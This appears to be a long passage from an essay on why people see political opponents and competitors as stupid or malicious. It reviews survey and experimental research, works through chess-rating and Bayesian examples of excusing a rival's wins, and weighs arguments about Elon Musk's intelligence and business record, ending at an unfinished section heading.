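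The other poll, reported in Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2018), let people choose from a list of adjectives. According to The Hill's *Most Dems view Republicans as racist and sexist*, 54% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans described the other party as "ignorant", while only 21% and 23% chose "evil". Hartman and colleagues count this as support for the view that people see their opponents as more stupid than evil. But members of both parties chose a milder moral criticism more often than "ignorant", with 61% of Democrats choosing "racist/bigoted/sexist" and 54% of Republicans choosing "spiteful".

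Even the share of people who choose "evil" varies a great deal between polls. *We shouldn't assume bad intent from those we disagree with* (Morgan, 2025) cites polling by Johns Hopkins University before the 2024 election in which nearly half of eligible voters considered people in the other party "downright evil", about twice the figure from 2018. Opinion may have hardened, but the two polls worded their questions differently, so comparing them can't establish that it did.

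People express these judgements much less often when they answer in their own words. In a poll by ABC News (2026), Republicans' main complaints about Democrats were that they disliked the party in general, that it was too liberal or socialist, and that they disliked its policies. Another 8% called Democrats corrupt, self-serving or inclined to favour the powerful, and 5% called them dishonest. Only 6% called them morally wrong, evil, violent or ignorant. A list of insults probably draws out some contempt that people would not otherwise express.

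Many people see their opponents as both. In Pew's 2022 survey, 53% of Republicans applied at least four of five bad traits (immoral, dishonest, closed-minded, unintelligent and lazy) to Democrats, and 43% of Democrats did the same to Republicans, up from 30% and 22% in 2016. Anyone who chose at least four left out at most one, so they must have chosen "immoral" or "dishonest" and also "unintelligent" or "closed-minded". If closed-mindedness counts as a fault of reason, roughly half of partisans faulted both the reasoning and the morals of the other side.

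### Selfishness, hatred and the worst motive

Most research on malice has asked people only about opponents' motives. In *On Attributing Negative Motives to Others Who Disagree With Our Opinions* (2005), the social psychologist Glenn Reeder and colleagues first looked at the war in Iraq. People who opposed the war saw more selfish motives behind it than its supporters did, according to the abstract in Bakadesuyo's *Are people who disagree with you inherently evil?*

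By itself, that result could have an innocent explanation. Someone who had honestly concluded that selfish men started the war would have a good reason to oppose it, so the opinion about motives may have come first. Reeder's later studies are harder to explain this way. People also attributed worse motives to ordinary citizens who disagreed with them about the war, and a fourth study produced similar results on issues such as abortion and gay marriage, though there the bias was mostly confined to people who were highly involved. *Hanlon's Razor* (Ballantyne and Ditto, 2021) adds that Reeder's subjects suspected their opponents of hidden motives and tended to doubt that those opponents knew their own motives.

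Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014), in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, compared two motives for taking part in a conflict, love of one's own group and hatred of the other. In their first study, 285 Americans rated the motives of either their own party or the opposing one on a 7-point scale. People thought their own party acted more from love (4.47) than from hate (3.63), and the other party more from hate (4.56) than from love (3.53). Only 19% of the sample leaned Republican, but the two parties' answers did not differ in any important way.

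The researchers asked 497 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians why many people on each side supported attacks across the border of Gaza, using a 4-point scale. Israelis rated their own side's motives at 3.10 for love and 2.30 for hate, and Palestinians' motives at 2.23 for love and 3.27 for hate. Palestinians rated Israelis' motives at 2.77 for love and 3.45 for hate, but rated their own side's love (3.34) and hate (3.29) almost equally. The researchers suggest that a weaker group may find it more acceptable to express anger.

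Waytz and colleagues use "bias" to mean a tendency to answer in a certain way, whether or not the answers are true. Each side's description of the other contradicts the other's description of itself, so somebody must be wrong, but the ratings don't show who. People on each side could be describing themselves too favourably, their opponents too harshly, or both. If we accept people's descriptions of themselves, the Israelis estimated Palestinian hatred almost exactly (3.27, against the Palestinians' own rating of 3.29) but underestimated how much Palestinians acted out of love for their own people.

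In another sample of 498 Israelis, those who attributed Palestinian violence more to hatred were less willing to negotiate (a correlation of −0.23) and more inclined to believe that Palestinians could not change (0.27). These correlations are modest, and the causation could run in either direction.

In the last study, Waytz and colleagues offered some of 331 Americans money for judging the other party accurately. People without the offer thought the other party acted much more from hate (5.27) than from love (3.89). Those with the offer rated love higher, at 4.70 against 4.35. This change is far bigger than in the main experiments of Rathje and Stein, where payment removed less than half of the partisan gap. It is also harder to interpret, because nobody can look up how much Republicans hate Democrats. Participants may have guessed that the researchers would count a generous answer as correct.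 But those offered money were also somewhat more optimistic about political agreement, which suggests that a few of them meant their answers. They were not clearly more willing to negotiate.

More recently, Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, found that Americans who felt more threatened rated the other party's motives more negatively, while their ratings of their own party did not depend on how threatened they felt. Feeling threatened may make people think worse of their opponents, but people may also feel threatened by opponents they already believe are full of hatred.

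One line of research concerns strangers rather than political opponents. In *The worst-motive fallacy* (Walmsley and O'Madagain, 2020), 323 people each read a short story about someone with a good and a bad reason for a plan. For example, a politician wants to hire an unemployed engineer both to help him and to have him send misleading messages to her opponent's voters. The engineer refuses to send the messages, so she can either give him ordinary maintenance work or hire a hacker to mislead the voters. Readers guessed which she would choose and rated both motives from −10 to +10.

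Readers tended to expect the character to act on the motive they rated as worse, but said that they themselves would have made the better choice. People also expect characters to act on the more extreme motive, whether good or bad. For example, they would presumably expect someone who wants both to end world hunger and to annoy a colleague to act on the first motive. Readers still tended to expect the character to act on the worse motive when the researchers allowed for this effect of extremity.

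The researchers then registered their predictions and repeated the experiment with the four original stories and eight new ones. The main effect held for the original stories but not for the new ones, and it disappeared across all 12 combined. Readers found the good motives in the new stories more extreme than the bad ones, which the researchers say may have hidden the effect, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the data. They also excluded 41% of the responses, mostly because people failed attention checks or took the test more than once, and they warn about the quality of the data.

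"Fallacy" is also a strong word for these answers, because a fictional politician has no real main motive for readers to get wrong. One of the original characters is deciding whether to buy a neighbour a present or beat up a pensioner for his money, so it is not very cynical to expect the worst of him. The more reliable finding, which also held for the new stories, is that people expect others to behave worse than they would themselves, though even that could come from people thinking too well of themselves.

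These results don't contradict Hartman's finding that people see their opponents as stupid more than malicious. Reeder, Waytz and their colleagues asked people about motives, and Walmsley and O'Madagain did not ask their readers to consider anyone foolish. A person can think that most opponents are confused and still assume the worst when asked about their motives.

### Why would people judge opponents this way?

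Naive realism is the explanation psychologists mention most often. Hartman and colleagues take it to predict that opponents will seem stupid, since people assume that anyone who disagrees with them must be missing something they can see. Similarly, Stanley, Whitehead and colleagues found in *Exposure to Opposing Reasons Reduces Negative Impressions of Ideological Opponents* that people think their opponents are less likely than their allies to have good reasons for their positions. But Ballantyne and Ditto use naive realism to explain why people see opponents as malicious. People who are sure that their views follow from the correct moral principles will conclude that those who disagree have bad principles.

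People tend to see their opponents as ignorant when they feel certain of the facts, and as wicked when they feel certain of the moral question. Naive realism therefore explains why people look down on opponents but does not predict which of these judgements they will make. In most political disputes, people feel certain of both the facts and the moral question.

Research on the "true self" offers a reason why people might see opponents as stupid rather than malicious. People see morality, more than memory or personality, as the core of who someone is, and they usually think this core is good, even in members of groups they dislike. They are therefore likely to think an opponent has been misled. Hartman and colleagues note that after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, many commentators described the rioters as brainwashed or manipulated. The true-self explanation is plausible, but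 the four studies did not measure beliefs about true selves. It also fits poorly with Pew's 72%, and with the Israelis who saw Palestinians as hateful and unable to change.

A third candidate is the fundamental attribution error, since "he is stupid" and "he is wicked" both blame the person and ignore his circumstances. In 1979 the social psychologist Thomas Pettigrew extended the idea to groups, calling it the *ultimate attribution error*. People who make this error exaggerate the bad character of a group they dislike when they explain its behaviour. Leonard, Sundblad and Thomas (2020), in *Attribution and Ideology in American Politics*, looked for such errors by having 26 people rank statements about economic inequality. Republicans mostly explained wealth and poverty by effort, and Democrats by schools, wages and policy. The researchers conclude that the right relies too much on character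 in its explanations.

That result is tentative, since it comes from 26 people, many of them students at one private college. The two parties also disagree about how far effort explains poverty. But the study does raise a difficulty for explaining contempt by the attribution error. If Democrats tend to explain poverty by circumstances, but 63% of them call Republicans immoral, then they blame character in some people but have no general habit of doing so.

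In 2001 the psychologists John Sabini, Michael Siepmann and Julia Stein objected to the idea of the fundamental attribution error. They argued that psychologists cannot cleanly separate causes inside a person from causes in the situation, because a situation affects people through what they want and fear. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, many people obeyed an order to give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks. The usual conclusion is that the situation was stronger than their character. Sabini and his colleagues thought that observers underestimate the wish to avoid embarrassment and save face, and that this wish is as much a part of the person as cruelty is.

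If they are right, people who misjudge an opponent may be correct to look for an inner cause but choose the wrong one. Suppose a manager backs a hopeless plan because she can't bear to contradict her boss in front of the department. A colleague may conclude that she is stupid or that the boss has promised her something, when she is only embarrassed. The objection does not undermine the results of Hartman or Waytz, since both compared one inner explanation with another (stupid against evil, love against hate).

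Waytz and colleagues offer two more explanations for the pattern they found. One is that opponents show their anger in public and their affection at home, so an outsider mostly sees the anger. The other is motivated reasoning, because people like to believe that their own side is loving and the other hateful. The researchers acknowledge that the payment experiment fits both explanations, since money might make people want the truth more or try harder to imagine the other side's point of view. Reeder stressed how bad people are at imagining the other side's point of view, in comments reproduced by Stanford CIS (2007). He found that the bias is concentrated among highly involved people, which looks like evidence for a motive, although such people have probably also met more angry opponents.

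### Beyond American parties

Most of this evidence concerns American party politics. The main exception is the Israeli and Palestinian surveys, which come from a violent conflict unlike most other disagreements. Hartman's participants were all American and answered before the Capitol attack.

Whether people see their opponents mainly as stupid or as immoral seems to depend on who is judging whom. Hartman and colleagues cite research in which Christians regard atheists as highly immoral but not necessarily unintelligent, while atheists regard Christians as less competent in science. We therefore can't infer from a survey of Democrats and Republicans whether AI sceptics and AI-risk advocates mainly think each other foolish or dishonest.

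People's opinions of a group also don't always match their opinions of its members. *The psychological reason we judge groups much more harshly than individuals* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) reports research in which people saw themselves as moral and other individuals as decent, but thought less well of groups. A Democrat who tells a pollster that Republicans are immoral may still think his Republican brother-in-law is a decent man.

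## What should you conclude about a rival you think stupid who keeps beating you?

Democrats and Republicans can call each other stupid for decades because there is no clear measure of which side reasons better. In sport and business, wins and losses provide a rough measure. Someone who keeps losing to a rival he considers a fool has some evidence that he has misjudged the rival, himself or both. That evidence is weaker if something else could have caused the losses.

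### Chess players who know their own ratings

Every regular tournament chess player has an official rating, which rises with good results and falls with bad ones, and organisers print it beside his name. He therefore can't think well of his chess just by choosing a convenient definition of "good", as drivers can when they judge their driving. Heck, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, surveyed 3,388 rated players from 22 countries, with an average of 18.8 years of tournament play. They asked the players what rating would reflect their true current ability, and how they would do in imaginary ten-game matches against opponents with various ratings.

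The players knew their ratings but, on average, put their true ability 89 points higher. Young (2025), summarizing the study, reports that about 29% thought their rating was accurate and 14% thought it was too high. The weakest players overrated themselves most, while the top players judged their ability about right.

To see what 89 points means, one needs the formula behind the ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised:

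expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A win scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If two players have the same rating, d is 0 and each expects to score half the points. If one is rated 89 points higher, 10^(−89/400) is about 0.6, and the higher-rated player expects to score 1/1.6, or 62.5%. So a player who overrates himself by 89 points expects to score 5 points to an equal's 3, when they should average the same score. Patrick Heck, the study's lead author, said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?* that he "would not feel good" about playing someone 89 points above him.

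The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so a player who overrates himself by 89 points expects the same result as one who underrates his opponent by 89, and would be equally surprised to lose. The survey, however, asked players about themselves and about imaginary opponents, not about rivals they despised.

Some of the players who thought their ratings were too low could have been right, because a rating lags behind the ability of anyone who is improving. The researchers therefore checked the ratings a year later, and only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the level they claimed. That is a bad result, though not quite as bad as it sounds. After each game, the system adjusts a rating like this:

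new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

In international chess K is 20 for most established players. By a rough calculation, a player who is 89 points better than his rating would close half the gap in about 24 games against opponents with ratings like his, so a year is long enough for active players to do this. But ratings fluctuate, and even if every claim had been exactly right, only about half of the players would have been at or above their claimed rating on any given day. Some people also play too few games for their ratings to change much. The 11.3% should therefore be compared with a figure below 50%, not with 100%, and it still falls well short.

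The study doesn't establish why the players overrated themselves. They may have wanted to, perhaps because self-flattery is pleasant. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments* describes separate research by Joyce He and Stéphane Côté, in which people with low skills and a lot of unwarranted confidence reported more satisfaction with their lives, though the researchers had not set out to test this. Weak players may also overrate themselves without wanting to, because they lack the knowledge to see what they are doing wrong, as the psychologist David Dunning has long argued.

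### What ten games should teach

Suppose Dora and Erik both have a rating of 1500. Dora thinks Erik is a bit dim and that she is really 89 points better. They play ten games with no draws, and she wins two.

If they are equal, the probability of any particular sequence of two wins and eight losses is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098. If Dora is 89 points better, it is 0.625² × 0.375⁸, or about 0.00015. The likelihood ratio is about 6.4 to 1 in favour of equality. Each loss multiplies the odds of equality by 0.5/0.375, or 1.33, and each win divides them by 0.625/0.5, or 1.25.

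If Dora was 90% sure she was better, her odds were 9 to 1. They should now be 9/6.4, or about 1.4 to 1, a probability of 58%. She can still think she is the better player, but not with much confidence. She should also consider that Erik may be better. The results are nearly 22 times as likely if he is 89 points better than if she is.

Suppose Dora has an excuse for each loss. She says her rival got lucky in one game, must have had help from a computer in another, and won a third because the room was too hot. In business, she could add that foolish investors keep giving him money. Like the heckler's talk of luck, each excuse makes the likelihood ratio of a loss 1, so the eight losses don't change her odds. If she also counts her two wins at full value, her odds of being the better player rise from 9 to 1 to about 14 to 1, which makes her 93% sure that she is better after losing eight games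 to two.

Dora may never notice this, because each excuse, such as bad luck, sounds plausible by itself. Her mistake shows only when the games are taken together, since luck should have won her a few as well.

### How related beliefs protect one another

The political scientist Andrew Little, in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* (2019), built a mathematical model of this kind of thinking. He divides beliefs into *core* beliefs, about which people want to reach a particular conclusion, and *auxiliary* beliefs, about which they don't mind either way. Dora's core belief is that Erik is a weak player. Her beliefs about luck and referees are auxiliary, and they are what earlier sections called supporting beliefs. In the model, a person settles on the set of conclusions that maximises

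log(probability of the conclusions given the evidence) + value of believing them

The logarithm stands for the accuracy goal and the other term for the directional goal. If the uncertainties follow bell curves, the solution for a core belief is simple:

distortion = strength of the wish × remaining uncertainty

The uncertainty here is a variance, the square of how far off one expects to be. People therefore distort most what they know least about. They change auxiliary beliefs only to keep the whole story believable.

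Little mostly has in mind people judging themselves or a politician they like, but the same formulas apply to someone who wants a rival to be weak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Dora puts Erik's strength at 1400 and expects to be off by 100 points. He then plays a tournament at the level of an 1800 player, and one tournament is also typically off by 100 points. A neutral person with the same starting belief would rate Erik at 1600, with a remaining variance of 5,000, and put the other 200 points down to luck. If Dora's wish has a strength of 0.02, it lowers her estimate by 0.02 × 5,000 = 100 points, so she rates him at 1500 and puts 300 points down to luck.

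Luck is a weak excuse in the long run, because more results reduce the uncertainty about a rival's skill. If Erik averages 1800 over nine tournaments, a neutral person will rate him at 1760 and Dora will rate him at 1740. Her low opinion of him still lowers her estimate a little, but she has learned from his results.

An excuse that does not average out protects her opinion of Erik much better. Suppose Dora also suspects that the arbiters favour him, by an amount she puts at zero, give or take 100 points. She can learn from the results only the sum of his strength and the favouritism. Even after thousands of tournaments at 1800, a neutral person's best estimates would be 1600 for strength and 200 for favouritism, and the variance would not fall below 5,000. Dora therefore still rates Erik at 1500 and attributes the other 300 points to favouritism. Further victories will not change her mind,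 because she would need separate evidence about the arbiters.

Little gives the example of a newspaper report that a politician has abused her office. A reader who likes the politician can decide that the newspaper is biased, which makes it easier to keep believing that she is honest. Similarly, in *Biased learning from elections* (Little, Mack and Pepinsky, 2026), a party that wants to believe its platform is popular can infer that the election was unfair when it does badly. In this model, holding more elections makes the parties disagree more about whether the system is fair, even if their platforms move closer together.

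Wishes can also make people less responsive to good and bad performance. In one version of Little's model, people feel unwelcome news more keenly the worse it gets, and so distort it more. Dora would then explain away a larger share of Erik's brilliance the more brilliantly he played. Little, Schnakenberg and Turner (2022), in *Motivated Reasoning and Democratic Accountability*, call the weaker link between performance and belief *desensitization*. They conclude that motivated reasoning harms democratic accountability mainly through desensitization and less through the disagreement between the two camps. If voters' opinions hardly depend on how well a politician governs, the politician has less reason to govern well.

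These are models, not observations, and Little says his main aim is to show that many known results follow from one idea. Little, Schnakenberg and Turner also show that fully Bayesian voters with different preferences or information can match the voters in their model. So we can't tell from someone's stubbornness alone that he is protecting a wish. Druckman and McGrath found the same difficulty in research on climate opinions. The experiment in which quiz players played down an opponent's perfect score is better evidence that people do this, though one perfect quiz score is much easier to explain away than nine tournaments.

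Better feedback may even make things worse. *Overconfidence and Prejudice* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2019) models a person who is certain that his ability is higher than it is and who reasons perfectly about everything else. His results are worse than he thinks he deserves, so he concludes that something is holding him back and helping his competitors, and he therefore underrates them.

Suppose Dora is certain she is a 1589 player, when she and Erik are both really 1500. If her results are as noisy as her direct evidence about unfairness, their formula implies she will come to believe that unfair treatment lowers her results by about 45 points and raises Erik's by the same amount, so she will rate him at about 1455. If her results become four times as precise (a quarter of the variance), she can blame less on luck, and the imagined unfairness grows to 71 points.

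Removing one excuse also strengthens others. In one example, a white man who learns that employers do not discriminate against men comes to believe more firmly that they discriminate against white people. Better information about other people's ability does help in the model, for instance from knowing them personally. All of this assumes that nothing can change the person's opinion of himself, which is too strong for most people. The best chess players rated themselves about correctly, so some people do seem able to learn from feedback, or perhaps they never overrated themselves.

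### Forgetting that rivals are skilled too

People can underrate their competitors without feeling contempt for them. In an experiment reported in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Camerer and Lovallo, 1999), each person in a group decided privately whether to enter a market that had room for only a few firms. The top-ranked entrants, up to the market's capacity, shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. With four places and ten entrants, the entrants as a group would lose $10. Chance decided the ranking in some rounds, and the entrants' skill at puzzles or trivia decided it in others.

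More people entered when skill decided the ranking. The difference was largest in groups whose members had volunteered after hearing that people who were good at trivia could earn more. They seem to have expected to do well because they were good at trivia, forgetting that everyone else had probably volunteered for the same reason. Camerer and Lovallo call this *reference group neglect*. Many subjects entered even though they had forecast enough entrants for the group to lose money, so they misjudged how good their competitors were rather than how many there would be.

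Other researchers have suggested that people prefer uncertain bets that depend on their own competence, in which case they might enter too often without being overconfident. On difficult tasks, people tend to think they are worse than others, because they notice how hard the task is for them and forget that it is hard for everybody.

Real entrepreneurs show a pattern similar to the experiment's. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg surveyed 2,994 of them in 1988, and 81% put their own chances of success at 70% or better, but only 39% said the same of businesses like theirs. Some may have had good reasons to expect to do better than average, but probably not that many.

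### When the excuse is reasonable

Blaming losses on something other than one's own ability can be rational. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, argues that a Bayesian who meets an unexpected result should divide the blame among its possible causes, with most going to whatever she was least sure of. *When Rituals Fail* illustrates this with a rainmaking ritual that brings no rain. People who are very sure that the ritual works will conclude that somebody broke a taboo.

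Chess shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that before the match there was a 1% chance that Erik was using a computer, and that with one he would win 80% of the games whether or not Dora was the better player. Someone who began with a 50% chance that Dora was better and a 50% chance that the two were equal should now put the chance of cheating at 11% and the chance that Dora is better at 17%. But if Dora began 99% sure that she was better, then by the same calculation she should put the chance of cheating at 30% and still be 95% sure that she is better.

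Both of them have followed Bayes' rule exactly. Dora's accusation would look paranoid to the other person, but it follows from her confidence in herself, so the important question is whether that confidence is reasonable. In chess it would be hard to defend, since her public rating is the same as Erik's. A grandmaster who lost eight games in ten to an unknown club player would have much better grounds for suspicion.

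Similarly, in Little's model, people with no stake in the matter tend to treat a test as good when its result is close to what they expected, and they decide it was bad when the result is wildly surprising.

### What each explanation predicts about the next contest

People can defend almost any explanation of past results, so it is better to compare explanations by what they imply about results nobody has seen yet.

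| Explanation of a rival's wins | What one should expect if it is true |
|---|---|
| He was lucky | His results fall back to what people expected before he started winning |
| He has more money | He loses his advantage against people with equal funds, and others with his funds do about as well as he does |
| The rules or referees favour him | His lead shrinks when someone neutral enforces the rules |
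| He has a different skill from the one being judged | He keeps winning contests that reward that skill, but does no better than others elsewhere |
| He is better than you thought | He keeps winning with equal funds and neutral referees |
| You are worse than you thought | You also lose to other people of his standard |

Luck is the easiest of these to test. If Dora and Erik are equal, Erik has about a 5.5% chance of winning at least eight games out of ten, which is unlikely but not astonishing, and about a 0.3% chance of doing it twice in a row. If Dora says he was lucky, she should expect to win about half of the next ten games. If she won't bet on that, she probably doesn't believe her own explanation.

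How plausible luck is also depends on how many able and inept people were competing. In the invented figures from the Musk example, an able leader succeeds at a big venture 60% of the time and an inept one 20% of the time. If 1,000 inept founders and 250 able ones each start three independent ventures, about 8 of the inept founders and 54 of the able ones will succeed every time, so 87% of the people with perfect records are able. With only 10 able founders, about 2 would have perfect records, against the same 8 inept ones. People hear much more about winners than losers, so they easily forget how many inept founders have tried.

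Some contests also involve more luck than others. Park and Santos-Pinto (2010), in *Overconfidence in Tournaments*, asked poker and chess players to predict how well they would do relative to others in real tournaments. Both groups were too optimistic, but the chess players' predictions were informed, while the poker players' were random guesses with an upward bias. Luck matters more in poker, which makes it harder to learn from results, but chess players also know more about their opponents' ability, so either or both could explain the difference. *Unskilled and optimistic* reports that weaker players in the study were more overconfident than better ones.

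Winning often makes the next win easier because it brings in money. Suppose the money from one success would let an inept owner succeed at the next venture 70% of the time and an able owner 80% of the time. A second success would then have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.14, instead of 3. So it is also a mistake to treat each win in a long streak as fresh evidence of genius. But "he only won because he was rich" is a poor explanation if he started with nothing and earned the money by winning. It is best to compare him with other people who had the same amount of money at the same time.

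Unfair rules are harder to test, because favouritism and strength can produce the same results. Dora could ask for a rematch in a room where nobody has access to a computer. Business and politics rarely offer rematches, but their rules differ from place to place and change over time. If a company does well only in countries where its owner has friends in government, that supports the charge of unfairness. If it does equally well where the government dislikes him, that counts against the charge. A person who alleges unfairness should be able to name some change that would remove the advantage. If they dismiss every neutral referee as part of the plot, their accusation no longer predicts anything.

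The same test applies to the claim that a rival wins because fools back him. If the claim is right, he should do worse when his backers are experts or stand to lose their own money. But a rival who has repeatedly attracted backers will probably keep attracting them.

A person can be right that a rival is stupid, in some sense of the word, and still be wrong to expect him to lose. The rival may also win by lying, which would be a reason to think worse of his character and to expect him to keep winning until someone catches him. In either case, anyone who has to compete with him should plan for him to keep winning at the same rate, unless there is reason to think the cause has gone away.

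Dora can also learn about herself from her games against other people. If she scores half the points against other 1500 players and only 20% against Erik, the reason probably has to do with Erik, who may have a style she handles badly or may be cheating. If she scores 20% against all of them, her own play is enough to explain her results against Erik.

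## Why do people disagree so sharply about whether technology leaders are competent?

Chief executives have no published skill rating like the ones chess players have. In early 2025, when Elon Musk was running DOGE (the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's drive to cut federal spending), people's guesses at his IQ ranged from 100 to 155.

Seth Abramson, an attorney and journalist who was writing a biography of Musk, made the lowest guess. TheWrap's *Author of Upcoming Elon Musk Biography Says ‘There Is No Evidence’* reports that he put Musk's IQ between 100 and 110 and saw "zero evidence" of anything higher. Noah Smith, who wrote the post about Musk's hecklers, put it in the mid-130s. According to *What Is Elon Musk’s I.Q.?*, the statistician Nate Silver thought Musk was "probably even a 'genius'", and a circulating screenshot showed Fox News giving 155, a figure from a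 junk website. IQ scores average 100, with a standard deviation of 15. A score of 110 is above about three quarters of scores, 135 is above 99%, and only about one person in 8,000 reaches 155.

None of the people arguing about Musk's intelligence had seen the result of an IQ test, and they mixed up at least four things: how well he would do on such a test, how good he is at building organisations, how sound his judgement is outside his own field, and whether he tells the truth.

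### How would he do on a test?

Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson reports that Musk scored 1400 on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, in the late 1980s, when high scores were rarer than they are now. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander calculates that 1400 beat about 99% of test takers, and he estimates an IQ of 130 to 135.

The SAT is not an IQ test, so Abramson could still be right. If, for illustration, the correlation between the two is 0.8, people who do as well as Musk on the SAT would have an average IQ of about 128, and about 2% of them would have an IQ of 110 or less. For Abramson to be right, either Musk must be a rare exception or the reported score must be false, and Alexander admits that Musk could have lied to Isaacson. Abramson later said he doesn't find IQ a valuable measure and had brought it up because Musk's fans do.

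People who have worked with Musk, or in the same fields, contradict one another. Max Levchin, a fellow executive at PayPal, mostly sided against Musk there and calls some of his decisions stupid. But he also recalls Musk, whose expertise was in a different system, giving a precise answer to a database problem that Levchin's engineers were stuck on, and the manuals showed that Musk was right. A software engineer who commented on Silver's newsletter called much of what Musk said about software after buying Twitter "absolute nonsense", and an electrical engineer thought the same of his remarks on electronics. Alexander, though, quotes someone with a master's degree in aerospace engineering who finds Musk's remarks on aerodynamics about right.

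Silver explains the disagreement by saying that Musk has a "spiky intelligence". He credits Musk with deep knowledge in some areas, particularly engineering, but thinks that helping to run a country takes "a much more rounded sort of intelligence". If he is right, honest witnesses can disagree because they saw Musk deal with different subjects. Most of these witnesses are anonymous, and people who stay at a company probably think better of the boss than people he has fired. An admirer could also use Silver's idea to excuse every blunder, so anyone who relies on it should say beforehand which subjects he thinks Musk is good at.

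### Are the highest earners the cleverest?

Smith doubts that IQ has much to do with Musk's success, and cites a study of Swedish men. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared 59,000 men's scores on a compulsory test for military service with their later pay. Higher earners had generally scored better, but only up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, average ability levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of 115, and the top 1% of earners had scored slightly worse than those just below them.

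Keuschnigg and colleagues had predicted a levelling-off because they thought family background and early lucky breaks matter more than ability in getting the best jobs. When the University of Amsterdam (2023) announced the study, it said luck "probably plays a major role", but the test scores and pay records don't measure luck.

Smith describes the result as IQ levelling off at high levels of *wealth*, but the study measured wages. This matters because Musk's fortune is mostly shares. Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023), in *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*, also used Swedish military tests and found that ability predicts income from capital much better than it predicts pay.

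The levelling-off may also be peculiar to Sweden, or to the Swedish data. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) repeated the analysis with Finnish conscripts and found a curve that closely matched the Swedish one for the lower nine tenths of earners, but then grew steeper. Terviö and two colleagues later found no levelling-off in Finland or Norway, with over 350,000 men in each country, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). Terviö could not explain the difference, but wondered whether high earners in Sweden take more of their income as capital, which does not count as pay, or whether some of them had not tried hard on the test. Top earners' scores are roughly similar across the three countries, with the top 1% in Finland and Norway scoring about one standard deviation above people in the middle.

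Smith's broader point, that running companies takes more than IQ, has better support. *Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) found that Swedish chief executives differ from other highly skilled professionals most in non-cognitive ability. The median head of a large company is in the top 5% of men on a combination of cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability and height, but few men who score that high ever run a large company.

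One of Alexander's readers showed how someone can be extremely unusual without being extremely intelligent. If one American in 1,000 is as intelligent as Musk, one in 10,000 is as intense, and the two traits are unrelated, about 30 of 300 million Americans match him on both.

### What does his business record show?

Smith bases his argument on the companies. He argues that even with unlimited money, almost anyone else would fail to find the best engineers, persuade them to join and work hard, and then raise tens of billions more.

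Abramson thinks Musk mostly bought his success. Investors in Musk's first company, Zip2, insisted that someone more experienced run it. The company that became PayPal removed him as chief executive after six months. He put money into Tesla when it was in trouble. Abramson grants that SpaceX is successful and novel, but credits much of this to Musk's lobbying of Barack Obama. "It does not take intelligence to throw money around and buy a company," he wrote. One of Silver's readers also doubts that Tesla and SpaceX would have got started without federal help.

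The argument from luck has a respectable theory behind it, a 2012 model by Denrell and Liu that Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains. Each person in the model has a fixed level of skill, and each success makes the next one more likely. This boost does little for the most skilled people, who succeed often anyway. It helps people of middling skill much more, and because there are far more of them, the luckiest end up at the top. When the boost is strong enough, the people with the most successes are less skilled on average than those with somewhat fewer. The model is a good reason not to assume that the richest founder is the most skilled, but it doesn't support the view that he is inept, since its lucky winners are still moderately skilled.

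Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, could also afford a rocket company, and Smith points out that his, Blue Origin, lags far behind SpaceX. That is only one rival, but it counts against the idea that anyone could have matched SpaceX by spending enough. Lobbying a president into backing an unproven rocket company also takes some ability.

Critics who expected Musk's companies to collapse have been wrong about SpaceX. Its flotation in June 2026 valued it at about $1.77 trillion and made Musk the first trillionaire on paper (Betz and Revell, 2026, *SpaceX makes historic debut; Musk solidifies status as world's first trillionaire*). He owns roughly four in ten shares (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *SpaceX IPO could make Elon Musk the first-ever trillionaire*). But the valuation reflects what investors expect, so it won't impress anyone who thinks that fools fund Musk. It also includes his AI company,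 xAI, which merged with SpaceX earlier in the year. SpaceX's satellites are harder to dismiss, because whether they work doesn't depend on what investors think.

Tesla's results are more mixed. Tesla (2026) reported 486,532 deliveries in the third quarter. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results*, notes that this was 2.1% fewer than a year before and that operating income fell by 56%. Some of the fall in income came from losing government support. Tesla sells regulatory credits to other carmakers, which use them to comply with emissions rules. According to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, income from these credits fell by 73% to $113 million. That is a drop of about $305 million, or about a third of the roughly $910 million fall in operating income. Excluding the credits, Tesla's gross margin on cars rose from 15.4% to 18.1%.

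Tesla also spent about $1.1 billion more on research than a year earlier, as it moved towards driverless cars, humanoid robots and AI. Whether that was foolish depends on products that are only starting to appear. Its driverless taxis had covered nearly 3.2 million kilometres by the end of September, several times the total three months earlier. But Tesla now plans to start making its new Roadster in 2028, which Musk originally promised for 2020.

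Dislike of Musk can distort how people read a single event. In April 2023 SpaceX's Starship rocket exploded a few minutes into its first full test flight, and many commentators treated this as a humiliation. O'Malley, in *Stop letting Elon Musk break your brain*, objects that Musk had said he wanted to "set expectations low" and that reaching orbit might take several attempts. Musk said this before the launch, so it was not an excuse made up afterwards. O'Malley acknowledges that Musk had also said he would count any flight that did not destroy the launch mount as a win, and that the flight damaged it.

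### Can he judge things outside his field?

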